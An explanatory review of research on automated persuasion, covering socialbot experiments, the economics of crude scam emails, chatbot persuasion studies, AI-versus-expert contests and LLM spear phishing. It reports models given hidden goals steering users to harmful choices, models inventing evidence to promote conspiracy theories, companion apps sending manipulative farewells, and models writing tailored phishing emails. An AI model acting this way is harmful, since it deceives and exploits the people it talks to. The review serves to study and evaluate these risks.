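A 2011 experiment gives the clearest response rates, because the researchers chose whom to contact and counted every reply. For *The Socialbot Network*, Boshmaf, Muslukhov and colleagues at the University of British Columbia created 102 "socialbots", programs that each controlled a fake Facebook profile. The bots sent friend requests and posted random quotations from a website as status updates, but did not hold conversations.

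The experiment ran for eight weeks. The bots first sent friend requests to people the researchers had picked at random. They then sent requests to the friends of those who had accepted, so each new request came from an account that already shared a friend with the recipient.

| Who received the request | Requests | Accepted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random strangers, from a male profile | 2,391 | 381 | 15.9% |
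| Random strangers, from a female profile | 2,662 | 595 | 22.3% |
| Friends of people who had accepted | 3,517 | 1,921 | 54.6% |

Of all the random strangers, 19.3% accepted. The rate rose with the number of mutual friends, reaching about 80% among people who shared the most with the bot. Acceptance rose by 35 percentage points between the two stages without a better program. Boshmaf and colleagues plausibly attribute this increase to the mutual friends, but the second group may also have been more open to strangers from the start. They were friends of users who accept strangers. They also probably had more friends than average, and people with more friends were more likely to accept in the first stage.

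The bots ended up with 3,055 friends and gained access to more of their personal data. The researchers could see 2.4% of these friends' email addresses and 0.9% of their phone numbers before the experiment, and 71.8% and 21.1% afterwards. The bots could also see more about roughly 1.1 million friends of these friends, most of whom had never received a friend request. For example, the share of visible birth dates in this group rose from 4.5% to 53.8%. The researchers encrypted the data, later deleted it, and made no money from it, but they note that such data has a market value and that sellers offered socialbots for up to $29 each.

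Facebook blocked only 20 of the 102 profiles, and did so because users had reported them as spam. In a pilot study, Facebook had blocked 93% of 15 profiles that posted no status updates and had no initial links to one another. A few random quotations and some fake friends seem to have helped the 102 profiles avoid being blocked.

The experiment had no human comparison group. Perhaps 19% of people would have accepted a request from any stranger with an attractive profile. In that case, the bots did as well as a human stranger would have, but only because the task required so little. Accepting a friend request also involves no immediate loss, so the result doesn't show how many people would have sent money.

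### Why a crude message can be profitable

Few people will send money to a stranger, yet frauds that ask for it persist. Many open with an absurd story about a fortune in Nigeria. In *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, Herley (2012) proposed that the absurdity helps the fraudster by filtering out people who would waste his time.

Sending the first email costs almost nothing. The expensive part begins when someone replies and the fraudster has to correspond with them, perhaps for weeks. Most people who reply will eventually become suspicious and pay nothing. Herley calls a person "viable" if they would pay in the end, and uses these symbols:

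- N is the number of people the fraudster could pursue, and M is the number of them who are viable.
- d = M/N is the density of viable people.
- G is the net gain from a viable person.
- C is the cost of pursuing someone who pays nothing.

A fraudster who corresponds with everyone gains G from each of the M viable people and loses C on each of the others. His total return is (d × G − (1 − d) × C) × N. This is positive only if

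d > C / (G + C).

For example, if 1% of people are viable, the gain from each must be more than 99 times the cost of a failure.

A filter changes the calculation. Let tp be the share of viable people whom the fraudster pursues and fp the share of non-viable people whom he pursues. He then makes a profit if

d × tp × G > (1 − d) × fp × C.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a scammer emails a million people, of whom one in 10,000 is viable, so M is 100. He gains $2,000 (G) from each viable person he corresponds with and loses $20 (C) on each of the others. Corresponding with everyone would be profitable only if the viable share, d, were above 20/2,020, or about 1%, but it is 0.01%. He can send either a plausible email, which attracts 80% of the viable people and 1% of the others, or a crude one, which attracts 30% and 0.01%.

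| | Plausible email | Crude email |
|---|---|---|
| Viable people who reply | 80 | 30 |
| Other people who reply | about 10,000 | about 100 |
| Overall response rate | 1% | 0.013% |
| Gain from viable people | $160,000 | $60,000 |
| Cost of the others | about $200,000 | about $2,000 |
| Result | loss of about $40,000 | profit of about $58,000 |

The crude email gets about 1/80 of the plausible email's response rate and fewer than half as many victims, but it is the only one that makes money. Nearly a quarter of the people who answer it will pay, compared with fewer than one in a hundred of those who answer the plausible email.

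Herley has little evidence about real scammers. He cites a website's collection of scam emails, of which 51% mentioned Nigeria and another 34% mentioned other West African countries. Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* objects that he has no data on which emails succeed. Beginners may just copy an easy and familiar format, and most of them may earn nothing. The objection is fair, because Herley's model proves that a crude message can be more profitable, but not that scammers choose it for that reason.

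The model also explains why Ashley Madison did not need a filter. Its canned messages cost almost nothing, and men paid through the website without any further work by staff. When C is close to zero, contacting everyone is profitable as long as a few people are viable. A language model that could cheaply take over a fraudster's correspondence would lower C in the same way.

### Selection among victims and bots

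These cases support the premise that simple systems already influence people. The victims handed over money and personal data, whereas many laboratory studies measure only opinions. The cases also show that crude automation can be profitable if it reaches enough people. But they are poor evidence that the average person is easy to manipulate, because the successes are selected in several ways.

Only a small share of the people contacted become victims. In the example above, the crude email makes a profit even though 999,970 of its million recipients lose nothing. Even at Ashley Madison, where paying was an ordinary part of using the site, only about 1.4 million US customers paid between 2002 and 2015, equal to roughly 7% of the site's nearly 19 million US profiles. That figure includes everyone who paid for reasons unrelated to bots.

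The people contacted were not typical either. Members of Ashley Madison and Match.com had joined hoping that somebody would write to them, so they expected messages from interested strangers. The same messages would probably have earned much less from people who were not looking for a partner.

The bots are a selected group too. Ashley Madison's bots became public because hackers leaked the company's files, and CyberLover became public because its seller advertised it. A bot that earned nothing would probably have left no record, so the known cases can't show how often such programs fail. The Facebook experiment largely avoids this problem because the researchers also reported the failures, but people gave up very little by accepting the request it tested.

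Selection also makes a scam script hard to use as a trivial-bot baseline. The crude email in the example finds 30 victims per million people, so in a test with 1,000 randomly chosen volunteers, it would have only about a 3% chance of finding even one. The evaluators would probably record a baseline of zero for a script that is profitable in the real world. A language model ten times as effective would also score zero in about three out of four such tests, so the evaluators would usually see no difference.

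## What a language model adds to a script or a fixed text

A language model may persuade more people than a leaflet for reasons that have little to do with how advanced the model is. The difference has four possible sources:

- Content: the facts and arguments that people read.
- Interaction: the chance to ask questions and get replies.
- Instructions: the goal and tactics that an operator gives the model.
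- Model capability: how much more a stronger model achieves with the same instructions.

Of the four sources, only model capability is specific to the model. A script can also contain good content, and even a menu of questions provides some interaction. To isolate one source, researchers have to hold the other three constant, which is difficult because a free conversation usually changes both what people read and how they read it.

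### Chatbots with prewritten answers

Without using a language model, Sacha Altay and colleagues at French research institutes built a chatbot that answered 51 common questions about COVID-19 vaccines. Users picked questions from a menu and read prepared answers. Vaccine specialists had approved these answers, according to *Chatbot for addressing COVID-19 vaccine hesitancy*, a press release from CNRS, France's national research centre.

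The experiment compared 338 chatbot users with 305 people who only read a brief paragraph. Healthcare in Europe's *Addressing coronavirus vaccine hesitancy* reported that after a few minutes with the chatbot, 37% more users had positive views of vaccination and 20% fewer refused it. The 20% is a relative change, as refusals fell from 36% to 29% of users. Changes in the control group were negligible.

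However, the control group's paragraph had only 90 words. The chatbot's users saw much more information, spent longer on it and could ask why they should trust the researchers. Any of these differences might explain the result, so Brand and Stafford removed them in *Using dialogues to increase positive attitudes towards COVID-19 vaccines* (2022). They recruited 716 people who had earlier described themselves as against the vaccines or neutral, and turned the French material into 20 dialogues of 200 to 500 words. Everyone read four dialogues and the same statement about the researchers' independence. One group chose its questions, and the other got a random selection.

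Refusals fell from 54% to 47% among the people who chose their questions and from 53% to 42% among those who did not. The difference between the groups was too small to be reliable, so choosing had no detectable benefit. Both groups changed about as much as the users of the French chatbot, although Brand and Stafford had also removed its chat window and typing indicator. Their experiment had no group without information, so part of the change may reflect a wish to please the researchers. That wouldn't affect the comparison between the two groups, which isolates one simple form of interaction.

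*Scaling up interactive argumentation by providing counterarguments with a chatbot* (Altay, Schwartz and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar result from an experiment on genetically modified food. Some people used a menu-driven chatbot to select replies to common objections, while others saw all the objections and replies at once. The chatbot improved attitudes more than a short description of the technology or a statement of the scientific consensus, but there was no evidence that it was more persuasive than the full list. Chatbot users tended to select the objections they believed most strongly, which should have helped, but people with the full list spent longer reading, which may have made up for it.

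In both experiments, plain text with the same arguments worked as well as letting people choose from a menu. With only a 90-word control, researchers would have attributed to the chatbot an effect that came mostly from its content. The material was accurate and openly argued, so these experiments tested fair persuasion. A menu might matter more or less in a manipulative script.

### A free conversation compared with a fixed message

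Unlike a menu, a language model can respond to whatever a person types. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) is the largest test of whether this helps. It involved 76,977 adults in the UK, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model that tried to persuade them, and rated it again. The conversations averaged nine minutes and seven turns. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

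Some participants instead read a 200-word message that a model had written. Conversation with GPT-4o moved people 2.94 pp further than its message did, which made it 41% more persuasive. For GPT-4.5 the gap was 3.60 pp, or 52%. These figures imply that the messages moved people by about 7 pp and the conversations by a little over 10 pp, so reading a message had roughly two-thirds of the effect of a conversation. Because a model wrote the messages, the comparison doesn't show how persuasive a human-written message would have been.

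It is also unclear how much of the remaining 3 pp comes from interaction, because a seven-turn conversation can include more facts than a 200-word text. Hackenburg and colleagues counted the checkable claims in each conversation and found that, across different prompts, each additional claim was associated with about 0.30 pp more persuasion. At that rate, ten extra claims would account for the whole gap. A cleaner test would have one group talk to the model and another read transcripts of those conversations, so that both groups saw equally long arguments but only the first could reply.

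A separate experiment, *Just the facts*, suggests that conversation alone does little to change people's minds. A model tried to talk people out of conspiracy theories under several sets of instructions. The conversations had no effect when the model had to persuade without presenting counterevidence, even though people could still talk to it freely.

A month after the conversations, between 36% and 42% of the shift that GPT-4o had produced remained. Hackenburg and colleagues also argue that models could outdo even elite human persuaders because models can produce facts almost instantly. Researchers tested this prediction in a 2026 contest with experts.

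### Model size, post-training and personalisation

Hackenburg and colleagues measured several other influences on persuasiveness. In the table below, "post-training" means further training after a model's initial training on a large body of text.

| Change | Average gain in persuasion |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in initial training | 1.59 pp |
| A later version of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size | 3.50 pp |
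| Open models: training on successful conversations | 0.26 pp (not significant) |
| Open models: a second model picks the most persuasive reply | 2.32 pp |
| Companies' own models: a second model picks the reply | 0.63 pp |
| A prompt that asks for facts and evidence | 2.29 pp |
| Information about the participant | 0.43 pp |

The best evidence on capability comes from the open models, which the researchers had all trained for conversation in the same way. A tenfold increase in computing power added 1.83 pp among these models. Size did not reliably predict persuasiveness among models that companies had post-trained by their own methods. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved people by 11.76 pp, compared with 10.51 pp for GPT-4.5 and 9.05 pp for Grok-3, although both were probably larger. An evaluator therefore can't infer a model's persuasiveness from its size, and a company that updates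 a model may change its persuasiveness without making it bigger.

The second model in the table is a reward model, trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's belief. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the reward model chose the one with the highest prediction. This raised the persuasive effect of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model small enough to run on a laptop, from about 6 pp to about 9 pp. That matched the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a much larger and more expensive model.

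This result matters for any claim that a frontier model (one of the most advanced available) creates a new risk. Suppose a developer finds that its new model moves people by 9 pp. If a manipulator could already get 9 pp from a small, free model with some extra training, releasing the new one adds little to what the manipulator can do. A comparison with the small model before that training would wrongly suggest that the new model adds 3 pp. To measure what a frontier model adds, evaluators should compare it with the best version of a small model that a determined person could produce.

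A reward model could also make a frontier model somewhat more persuasive after its release, much as the persona prompt raised GPT-4.5's score in the Turing tests. If small models are already persuasive, safeguards on the largest models will not stop people who use small ones.

The laptop-sized model wrote the replies, but a much larger reward model, a version of GPT-4o trained on tens of thousands of conversations with real people, judged them at every turn. The experiment therefore shows only that a small model can match a large one with a large model's help. How much it would cost a manipulator to copy the method depends on whether a small reward model would do nearly as well, which the experiment leaves open.

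Personalisation had a much smaller effect than its reputation suggests. The researchers gave the models each participant's initial opinion and reasons for holding it, and in some conditions also details such as age, education and party. No method of using this information added more than 1 percentage point. A fixed script can't adapt to its reader in this way, but on political issues this seems to make it only slightly less persuasive.

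### What the instructions contribute

Each model in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments received one of eight prompts. With the basic prompt, which only told the model to be as persuasive as it could, the average effect was 8.34 pp. A prompt that emphasised facts and evidence raised it to 10.60 pp. The basic prompt did better than two well-known techniques, moral reframing (appealing to the listener's own values) and deep canvassing (first drawing out the listener's views).

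When models made more factual claims, they also made more false ones. With the information prompt, 62% of the claims made by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under the other prompts. The false claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told the largest Llama model to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive.

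*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) varied the model's goal. Each of the 233 participants discussed three invented problems with one of three GPT-4o assistants. The problems concerned either money, such as which fitness tracker to buy, or emotions, such as a conflict with a close friend. Each problem had one good option and three harmful ones.

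The neutral assistant was told to help the user. The manipulative assistant had a hidden goal of steering the user towards a particular harmful option. A third assistant had the same hidden goal and a list of psychological tactics, including charm, guilt trips and urgency. Participants rated the options before and after a conversation of at least ten turns. The table shows how often their preference shifted to a harmful option, including shifts from one harmful option to another.

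| Type of problem | Neutral assistant | Hidden goal | Hidden goal and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Emotional | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |

The hidden goal raised the rate of harmful shifts by about 33 percentage points in the financial problems and 30 in the emotional ones, which correspond to odds ratios of about 4 and 5. The neutral group is essential here because harmful shifts in the financial problems were nearly half as common with an assistant meant to help as with one meant to do harm.

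But the neutral assistant gave good advice. In the financial problems, people shifted towards the best option in 31.7% of cases with the neutral assistant, compared with 5.3% with the manipulative one. The 33 pp difference is therefore between bad advice and good advice, and is probably larger than the difference between bad advice and no advice.

The list of tactics had no measurable effect on these decisions. Each manipulative group made only 114 financial decisions, so the experiment could easily have missed a difference of 10 percentage points. Even without the list, the assistant was already instructed to consider the user's emotions and the weak points of their personality. The tactics may also have made the manipulation easier to spot. In the financial problems, 28.9% of the people who talked to the assistant with the list mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 13.2%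 of those who talked to the assistant without it.

All three assistants used the same model, so the experiment isolates the effect of their instructions and provides no evidence about model capability. A script that praised the harmful option might have been just as effective, but Sabour and colleagues did not test one.

### An instruction to be accurate

Instructions can also reduce a model's influence. In four experiments reported in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a model instructed to argue for or against it.

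When the standard version of GPT-4o argued for the theories, it raised belief by 11.9 points on a 0-to-100 scale. In the next experiment, the researchers told the same model to use only accurate and truthful arguments, and the increase fell to 4.55 points, while its ability to talk people out of the theories hardly changed.

Part of the drop came from refusals. In 14.8% of the conversations, the model did not really argue for the theory and often argued against it, and belief fell by 14.4 points on average. In the rest, it argued for the theory but had only 64% of its earlier effect. Refusals and weaker persuasion seem to have contributed about equally to the drop. If the model had kept its full effect whenever it complied, the refusals alone would have reduced the average increase to about 8 points.

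The remaining 4.55 points show the limits of the safeguard. Only 5.9% of the model's checkable claims were false, down from 22.8%, but a selection of true facts can still create a false impression. The instruction to be accurate also changed the model's arguments, so the experiment measures the instruction's overall effect and can't separate it from the effect of the changed arguments.

The last experiment randomly assigned people to one of four newer models, all of which had explicit permission to invent evidence. The table shows the results when the researchers told each model to promote a conspiracy theory.

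| Model | Conversations in which it tried | Share of its claims that were false | Change in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 points |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 21.4% | 3.6% | −14.0 points |

GPT-5.2 made people less likely to believe the theories because it usually argued against them. Its score reflects propensity and gives little evidence of how persuasive the model would be without its safeguards. Among the three models that mostly complied, those that lied more did not change beliefs more.

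All three had larger effects than GPT-4o had in the earlier experiments. This may reflect growing capability, but the experiments also differed in their participants and instructions. Costello and colleagues also had no comparison group that read a fixed text or had no conversation. They relied on earlier experiments in which people who chatted with a model about something else hardly changed their minds. Those results make it likely that the conversations caused the changes, but a well-written conspiracy pamphlet might have produced many of them too.

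Changes in belief did not translate directly into action. Participants also wrote a social media post about the theory and said how likely they would be to share it. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief by 23.2 points, but the share of people willing to publish a post in favour of the theory rose by only 8.8 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Measured efficacy therefore depends on whether an evaluator tests belief or willingness to act.

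### One fixed sentence at the end of a chat

Companion apps, which offer users an artificial friend or partner, are one case where a fixed sentence was enough to change behaviour. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, collected 200 replies from each of six apps to goodbye messages. In five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of replies were manipulative, with rates from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. Some suggested that the user was leaving too early, and others implied that the companion would suffer. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on well-being, produced no manipulative replies. The audit did not record whether a model or a programmer had written the replies.

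The experiments that followed did use fixed text. In the first, 1,161 people chatted with a GPT-4 companion for 15 minutes and then sent a goodbye. The companion replied with one of six prepared sentences, determined only by the person's group. People could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

People who got an ordinary farewell sent 0.23 further messages on average and stayed for 16 seconds. Those who read "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing" sent 3.60 messages and stayed for 98 seconds. The other four manipulative sentences also kept people longer than the ordinary farewell did. The most effective sentence seems to have worked by making people curious, because those who read it did not report enjoying the chat more.

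All participants had talked to the same model under the same general instructions, so the difference between the groups began with a sentence that any script could print. But GPT-4 wrote the companion's later replies, and a cruder program might have lost people's interest sooner. In a second experiment with 1,160 people, the sentence worked equally well after five and fifteen minutes of conversation. De Freitas and colleagues did not test it without a prior conversation or after a chat with a program like ELIZA.

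## How language models compare with human persuaders

People already canvass, sell and defraud for a living, so the danger that a persuasive model adds depends partly on whether it persuades better than they do. A claim that a model persuades at "human level", like any human baseline, means little without details of the persuaders' skill, pay and preparation, and the medium they worked in. In a large experiment from 2026, ordinary volunteers shifted opinions by 4.7 percentage points in a typed chat, while coached debating champions shifted them by 9.7 points in the same task. A model with an effect of 7 points would outperform the volunteers but not the champions.

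### Who the humans are

AI researchers had already met this problem in tests of language understanding. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) examines SuperGLUE, a set of ten language tasks, each with a published human score. The workers who produced those scores earned between $3.60 and $23.75 an hour. For some tasks, the organisers admitted only workers who had scored at or above the median in training, and took the majority vote of five workers as the human answer. The human score on those tasks is therefore the score of a group of selected workers, which will usually do better than a typical person.

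How well human persuaders perform depends on the test conditions as well as on who is chosen. A professional may do badly on an unfamiliar subject without time to read up on it, and someone who is very effective door to door may be less persuasive in a typed conversation because they type slowly.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, lists what a developer should disclose about a human baseline, including the number of people, their qualifications, how the developer recruited them, what resources they had, and any differences between their test and the model's. A developer without a human baseline should explain why and offer another reference point, such as the scores of earlier models. These recommendations would apply equally well to persuasion, where a report should also state the persuaders' pay and the medium.

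### Rough parity in the early studies

Early comparisons between models and people gave conflicting results. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants, found in a search that ended in May 2025. It expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. By convention, a g of 0.2 is small. The pooled difference between models and people was 0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero.

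The studies did not all find parity. About 76% of the variation between their results reflected real differences rather than chance. The human baselines ranged from a public health authority's vaccine messages to live chats with crowd-workers. Five of the twelve comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and seven used a single message instead of a conversation. The model, format and subject together accounted for about 82% of the differences between results, but that many factors can fit almost any pattern in only twelve results. Rough parity is a fair summary of those years, but it is weak evidence of how a particular model compares with a particular kind of person.

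One of the seven studies, *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), paid its human persuaders for success. It recruited 1,242 people online and randomly made 354 of them persuaders. The others earned money for correct answers on a ten-question quiz, which they took either alone or while chatting with a human persuader or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the persuader had to steer the quiz taker towards one of two answers, which was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. The table shows how often quiz takers chose that answer.

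| Persuader's goal | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Paid human | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right answer | 88.6% | 85.1% | 3.5 pp |
| The wrong answer | 45.7% | 35.4% | 10.3 pp |
| All questions | 67.5% | 59.9% | 7.6 pp |

The results for wrong answers are the most relevant to manipulation. Some people would have chosen those answers without being persuaded, so the 10.3 pp difference between Claude and the human persuaders is more informative than Claude's raw rate of 45.7%. Claude became less persuasive over the course of the quiz, but the human persuaders did not.

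These human persuaders had a financial motive, but Liu and colleagues had not selected them for skill. The experiment therefore shows that a model from 2024 could beat motivated members of an online panel at steering quiz answers, but not how it would have done against skilled persuaders.

### The 2026 contest with experts

Kobi Hackenburg, who led the 2025 study in *Science*, then recruited human persuaders who should have been much harder to beat. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments run between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 "persuadees", the people whose minds the persuaders tried to change.

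In the first three experiments, each persuadee rated their agreement with one of ten positions on UK policy from 0 to 100. Software then paired them with either a model or a human persuader who was online at the time, and persuadees were not told which. An active control group chatted with a model about a neutral subject. The conversations had up to ten turns and lasted a median of 14 minutes, and afterwards everyone rated the position again.

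The models included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.20, all of which predate the models released in late 2026. They were instructed to persuade by providing information, the strategy that had worked best in the 2025 study. On average, they shifted attitudes by about 14 percentage points more than the neutral chat did. The table compares this effect with those of five groups of human persuaders.

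| Human persuaders | Background and preparation | Effect against neutral chat | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople (132) | Members of an online panel | 4.7 pp | about 9 pp |
| Selected laypeople (87) | Winners of a four-round online persuasion tournament | 7.2 pp | about 7 pp |
| Professional canvassers (19) | A median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers; received the issues a week ahead | 6.9 pp | 5.9 pp |
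| Elite debaters (56) | World championship debaters; about five practice conversations each | 8.3 pp | 6.0 pp |
| Coached elite debaters (43) | The same debaters after eight hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 pp | 4.1 pp |

The experts could research the issues in advance and had good financial reasons to try hard. They could compete for cash bonuses of £1,000, and the canvassers also earned £140 an hour. After coaching, the average debater earned about £267 in bonuses for individual conversations.

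The canvassers did no better than the tournament winners, who were amateurs. Canvassers usually talk to people rather than type, so the medium may have held them back. Still, hiring professionals for their experience would have given an evaluator no stronger a baseline than running a tournament among volunteers, so job titles are a poor substitute for measuring how well human persuaders do at the task.

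Group averages could hide a few exceptional people, so Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated a separate effect for each persuader in the first two experiments. The highest estimate, for one of the coached debaters, was 9.9 pp, which is 4 pp below the models' average. Their method pulls each person's score towards the group average, because debaters held only about 20 conversations each and a high score could be luck. Without that adjustment, 3 of the 318 estimates were significantly above the AI average, fewer than the 16 or so expected by chance alone.

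The models' lead was also large among people who started out opposed to the position. After talking to a model, 48% of them supported it, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders. The human persuaders' choice of style does not explain the gap. In 71% of their conversations, they reported relying more on stories, shared values or careful listening than on facts, and these conversations were no more persuasive than the ones that relied on facts.

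The coaching tool let the debaters chat with the AI that had beaten them and read its instructions. It also showed them how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person and what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more checkable claims. Their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 percentage points compared with their own results before coaching, an increase small enough to be chance.

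### Real donations

The fourth experiment measured donations rather than agreement with a policy, because agreement costs nothing. Persuadees received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. Before deciding, some talked to Claude Opus 4.6 and others talked to one of 18 canvassers recruited through AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the same charity between 2016 and 2023.

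Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised an extra 6.6 pence per person and the model an extra 21.3 pence. The model's lead of 14.7 pence, or 14.7 percentage points of the bonus, came partly from persuading more people to give, but mostly from larger gifts. The first version of the paper reported a lead of 10.8 percentage points, which was revised to 14.7 in November 2026. The earlier figure appears in *Import AI 462* (Clark, 2026), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark.

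The donation experiment is the strongest evidence that the models' advantage extends to behaviour, because it involved real money and canvassers from a firm that had worked for the same charity. But the researchers had told the model to explain concretely what a donation achieves, a strategy that an earlier experiment had shown to be effective, so part of its lead may be due to that research. The canvassers also worked by text, and people may give away a £1 bonus they have just received more readily than their own savings.

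### What remained after several months

In September 2026, the researchers contacted the persuadees again. The 2,782 people from the first three experiments who answered did so a median of ten months after their conversation.

| Persuader | Effect straight after the conversation | Effect 5 to 10 months later |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 pp | 1.9 pp |
| Human persuaders | 7.3 pp | 0.4 pp (not significant) |
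| AI's lead | about 5.6 pp | 1.5 pp |

The models were still more persuasive than the human persuaders, but had lost about six-sevenths of their effect. In the donation experiment, participants received another £1 about four and a half months after the conversation, and neither the model nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much participants gave.

This decay doesn't matter to a fraudster who needs one payment during the conversation, but it leaves very little of the effect for a campaign that talks to voters once, ten months before an election. Repeated conversations might maintain the effect or add to it, but the experiments did not test this.

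### An AI held to human speed

A further test in the second experiment probably explains most of the AI's lead. The elite debaters took about 95 seconds to write an average reply of 54 words, while the models produced replies of 294 words in less than a second. For some persuadees, the researchers therefore delayed the models' replies by an average of 92 seconds and instructed the models to keep them to roughly the debaters' length.

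Models follow instructions about length only loosely, so the researchers adjusted the word target every day. If E is the length they were aiming for, p is the share of conversations already collected, and M is the average message length so far, the next day's target was

(E − p × M) / (1 − p).

Suppose the aim is an average of 51 words per message and the first half of the conversations has averaged 60. The next target is (51 − 0.5 × 60) / 0.5 = 42 words, which brings the overall average to 51 if the model meets it. The slowed models ended up averaging 55 words per message.

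The unrestricted models led the coached debaters by 4.1 percentage points. With the restricted models, the difference was 0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points either way.

Hackenburg and colleagues think speed and length helped because they let the models present more information. The unrestricted models made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the slowed ones made about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims (on a logarithmic scale) accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasive effect. Slowing the models also lowered persuadees' ratings of the arguments and of how much they had learned by about 12 points each, roughly twice as much as it lowered their enjoyment or their sense of being understood.

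The claims did not have to be true to persuade people. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Persuadees were also poor at noticing false claims. How often a partner's claims were inaccurate had almost no correlation with whether persuadees thought the partner had made things up. The contest therefore measured persuasion in general, both fair and unfair.

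The number of claims probably does not fully explain how persuasive each side was. Judging from the figures, coaching raised the debaters from about three claims per conversation to between four and five. The slowed models made more than twice as many and had longer conversations (6.4 turns compared with 4.7), yet they were no more persuasive. If each claim were equally persuasive whoever made it, the slowed models should have won by a few percentage points, so the debaters' individual claims may have been more persuasive.

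The researchers also changed speed and length together, so the separate effect of each is unknown. A model that sends 294 words after a 92-second wait, or 55 words immediately, might do nearly as well as the unrestricted version or much worse.

### Whether speed is part of the capability

Opinions differ on whether human persuaders should be compared with the slowed AI or the unrestricted one. Clark says that humans can equal the AI only under "artificial constraints", which suggests that the unrestricted AI is the right comparison. The opposing view is that the unrestricted AI is doing a different task from its human opponent, because it sends five times as many words in a hundredth of the time.

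Researchers have had the same argument about computer games. *Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019) divides fairness between humans and machines into several dimensions. One is output fairness, meaning that both sides can take the same actions at the same speed. AlphaStar, Google DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, beat two professional players, but critics objected that it could control many units at once with inhuman efficiency. DeepMind later removed a different advantage by making the program move its view around the map as a human player must, and that version lost a live match to one of the two professionals.

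The case for slowing the AI is that doing so tests what most people mean by being good at persuasion. If a model won because it understood people better or chose better arguments, it should still win when limited to 55 words every 90 seconds. It didn't, so there is little evidence here of superhuman insight into what persuades people. This also affects forecasts, because replies that already arrive in under a second can't usefully get faster, and people can read only so much in a chat. Newer models may need some other strength to extend the lead.

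The case for leaving a model's speed unrestricted is that nobody who uses a model to persuade people has a reason to slow it down. We also count quickness as part of a person's skill. A salesperson who can answer every objection immediately is better at the job. Canaan and colleagues note that spectators praise a human player for knowing more or calculating further ahead, but may call the same advantages unfair in a machine. They add that a high rate of action may be unfair in a game but extremely useful in real work.

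The unrestricted comparison is usually the right one for a safety evaluation, because it measures what people would face. The slowed version is better suited to showing where the advantage comes from. A developer can use that knowledge, for example by testing whether limits on message length make a model less persuasive.

But the rules slowed the human persuaders too. To keep AI-generated text out of their messages, the researchers disabled copying and pasting, and the software stopped them from typing while they waited for a reply. A real campaign could give its staff a library of well-researched answers to paste in, and they could then send 300 words within seconds. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that their rules may have slowed people down. The contest did not include any debaters with prepared text.

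The contest also did not include a fixed text as a baseline. A page containing the same 37 claims might have much of the same effect, since 200-word messages had about two-thirds of the effect of a full conversation in the 2025 study in *Science*.

In other settings, the slowed AI is the realistic one. Fraud often depends on pretending to be a human friend or lover, and a model doing this can't answer every message with 300 words in under a second, because the other person would soon realise it was an AI.

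### Phishing emails

The natural human baseline for fraud is a working scammer, but researchers can rarely recruit one. Studies of phishing, which uses deceptive emails to make people click a link or reveal information, have used security experts instead.

*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) tested four kinds of email on 101 people, who were recruited mostly through universities and told to expect targeted marketing emails. The first group received an ordinary spam message, toned down until it got through spam filters. The second received an email written by human experts. For the third, an AI tool searched the web for information about each person, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote an individual message. The fourth group's emails came from the same tool, but a person could correct them before they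 were sent.

Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, ran a much larger test on 7,741 employees of a German university, as part of its regular security training. The researchers ran open models on their own computers. For the human baseline, a senior researcher with expertise in phishing wrote individual emails to 100 people, with five minutes to research each person and two minutes to write each email. The table shows how many recipients clicked the link.

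| Type of email | Heiding and colleagues | Czybik and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | 12% | 4.1% (written by a person); 3.7% (written by a model) |
| Tailored to each person by a model | 54% | 10.0% |
| Written by a human expert | 54% (one email for the whole group) | 24.2% (tailored to each person) |

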